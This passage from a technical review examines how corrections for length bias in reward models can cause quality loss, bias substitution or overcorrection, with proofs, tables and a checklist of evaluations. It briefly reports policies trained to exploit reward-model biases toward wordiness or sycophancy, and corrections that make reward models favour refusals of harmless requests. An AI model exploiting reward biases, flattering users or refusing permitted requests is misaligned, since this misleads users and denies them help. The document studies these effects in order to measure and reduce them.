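The proof uses a reward that gives equal weight to length, quality and a second unwanted trait, confidence, and adds them up. The three traits are unrelated in the test set. The correction removes length from the reward, and the developer then trains four different starting models with the corrected reward. Every score on the test set is the same in all four cases, because the test answers and the rewards haven't changed.

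The starting models differ in how length relates to the other two traits. With β = 1, removing length changes each of those traits by minus its correlation with length. The table follows the proof, except that it reverses the sign of the correlation between length and confidence, so that confidence rises instead of falling:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
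|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The proof holds only if the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting model. A developer who tests on the starting model's own answers and knows β can use the formula for the ideal policy to calculate each answer's probability after training, then reweight the answers to estimate the outcome. This estimate is poor when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, as in the earlier example where the average length rose to 325 tokens.

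Fixed tests are still useful despite the proof. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. Such a test helps a developer choose a promising reward model, but it can't confirm that a particular correction worked.

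Tests that record only which answer scores higher also miss changes in the size of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but the policy trains as if β had doubled. In the two-trait example, if a correction removed the weight on length and halved the weight on confidence, training would shift confidence by 0.25 instead of 0.5. A developer might think the correction had fixed the model's tone when it had only weakened the training.

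According to a second theorem, measuring the answers of both trained models is enough to identify the outcome. This is nearly true by definition, because those measurements define the outcomes. The theorem also assumes the developer can measure true quality and has a complete list of the unwanted traits. Votes alone provide neither the measurement nor the list, as earlier sections explained.

### What published corrections left unmeasured

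Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found none with enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded. Five had at least one setting in which quality fell. Another 12 reported better answers from the trained model but didn't track enough other traits to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The remaining 13 either didn't measure the correction's effect on the quality of a trained model's answers or didn't separate that effect from other changes.

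Several corrections from the previous section are among the 12, including FiMi-RM and the counterfactual pairs of Kim and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' reweighting is among the 13, because they didn't train a policy with it. Their reward model's sudden preference for short refusals of harmless requests could be a case of substitution or an overcorrection for length.

None of the 30 works measured how confident a trained model's answers were, although reward models are known to favour confident answers. A few tracked something other than quality. With CROME, a method that trains reward models on rewritten answers, best-of-N selection picked refusals of harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than with the uncorrected reward.

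The standard is demanding, and a correction that misses it hasn't necessarily failed. It is also debatable whether some of the corrections missed it. Lamparth and colleagues count the length penalty that Park and colleagues added to DPO as a miss, because at one setting the win rate on Reddit summaries fell from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues had reported that the drop was not statistically significant.

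### Two length corrections tested again

For two of the five works with falling quality, the evidence comes from new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. One is the local regression from the previous section. The other is a correction by Fein and colleagues that edits the reward model's internal representation of an answer, $h$. They average the representations of long answers and of short answers, take the difference as a direction $p$, scaled to length 1, and remove that direction from every new answer:

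$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Lamparth and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B Instruct write 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models pick the best, with and without each correction. The table shows the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. It also shows how often the answer picked after the correction beat the one picked before it, controlling for length:

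| Reward model | Correlation before | After local regression | After removing the direction | Win rate, local regression | Win rate, removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
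| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Local regression cut the average size of the correlation between reward and answer length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Four of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter answers.

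Correcting for length can create a length bias where there was none. Suppose answers to essay prompts are about 500 tokens long and score 5, while answers to questions about dates are about 50 tokens long and score 0.5. Within each group, length makes no difference to the score, but a regression across both groups still gives a reward of 0.01 per token. Subtracting that amount for every token puts an essay one point below another that had the same score but is 100 tokens shorter.

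Removing the direction worked better on four of the reward models. On the Allen Institute's model, it nearly eliminated the correlation, but the model picked worse answers, so even a check within each prompt can be misleading. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so this isn't a neutral comparison of the two methods, and most differences in win rate are small.

These tests show that a correction can pass one check and still lower quality. They didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or any other trait in the selected answers, so they don't show whether another bias replaced the original one or the correction went too far.

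### Biases that rise or fall together

In later work, Liu and colleagues trained policies with BiasReducer's edited rewards, and needless wordiness and sycophancy both fell relative to training with the original reward. This result doesn't rule out substitution, because BiasReducer can correct for both traits at once. The policy-training test also didn't measure stated confidence or factual accuracy, the two things that got worse under the length penalty.

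The two-trait formula also allows correcting one bias to reduce the other, which will tend to happen if wordiness and sycophancy are positively correlated in a model's answers. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (2026), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward either wordiness or sycophancy also showed more of the other.

But the relationship can go the other way. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Other users had judged each poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A reward for brevity could therefore favour answers that tell people they did nothing wrong.

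That is only a correlation, and it did not appear when the models gave their verdicts in response to a separate question. The penalty experiment also shortened answers without clearly changing sycophancy, which the team measured by how often a model changed its answer when a user challenged it. So the side effects of a length correction seem to depend on what kind of text it removes and on how the starting model writes.

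### Testing the trained model

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a correction run these checks:

1. Use the original and corrected rewards for best-of-N or a short training run, then compare the quality of the resulting answers. The judge should not use the same criteria as the reward.
2. Measure other traits in those answers, at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.
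4. Fit the correction to more than one kind of data, such as human votes and the choices of an LLM judge, and see whether the outcome changes.
5. Measure how reward varies with length among answers to the same prompt, as well as across all prompts.
6. Report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, to show whether it has changed the strength of training.
7. If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction.

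They also recommend claiming only "no substitution within the measured panel" when a correction passes. A correction that leaves confidence and sycophancy unchanged could still make a model refuse more often, and evaluators would miss this unless they also counted refusals.

The cost needn't be high for small models. Lamparth and colleagues ran all their experiments through paid interfaces or on a single rented GPU, including the 12 training runs with the length penalty.
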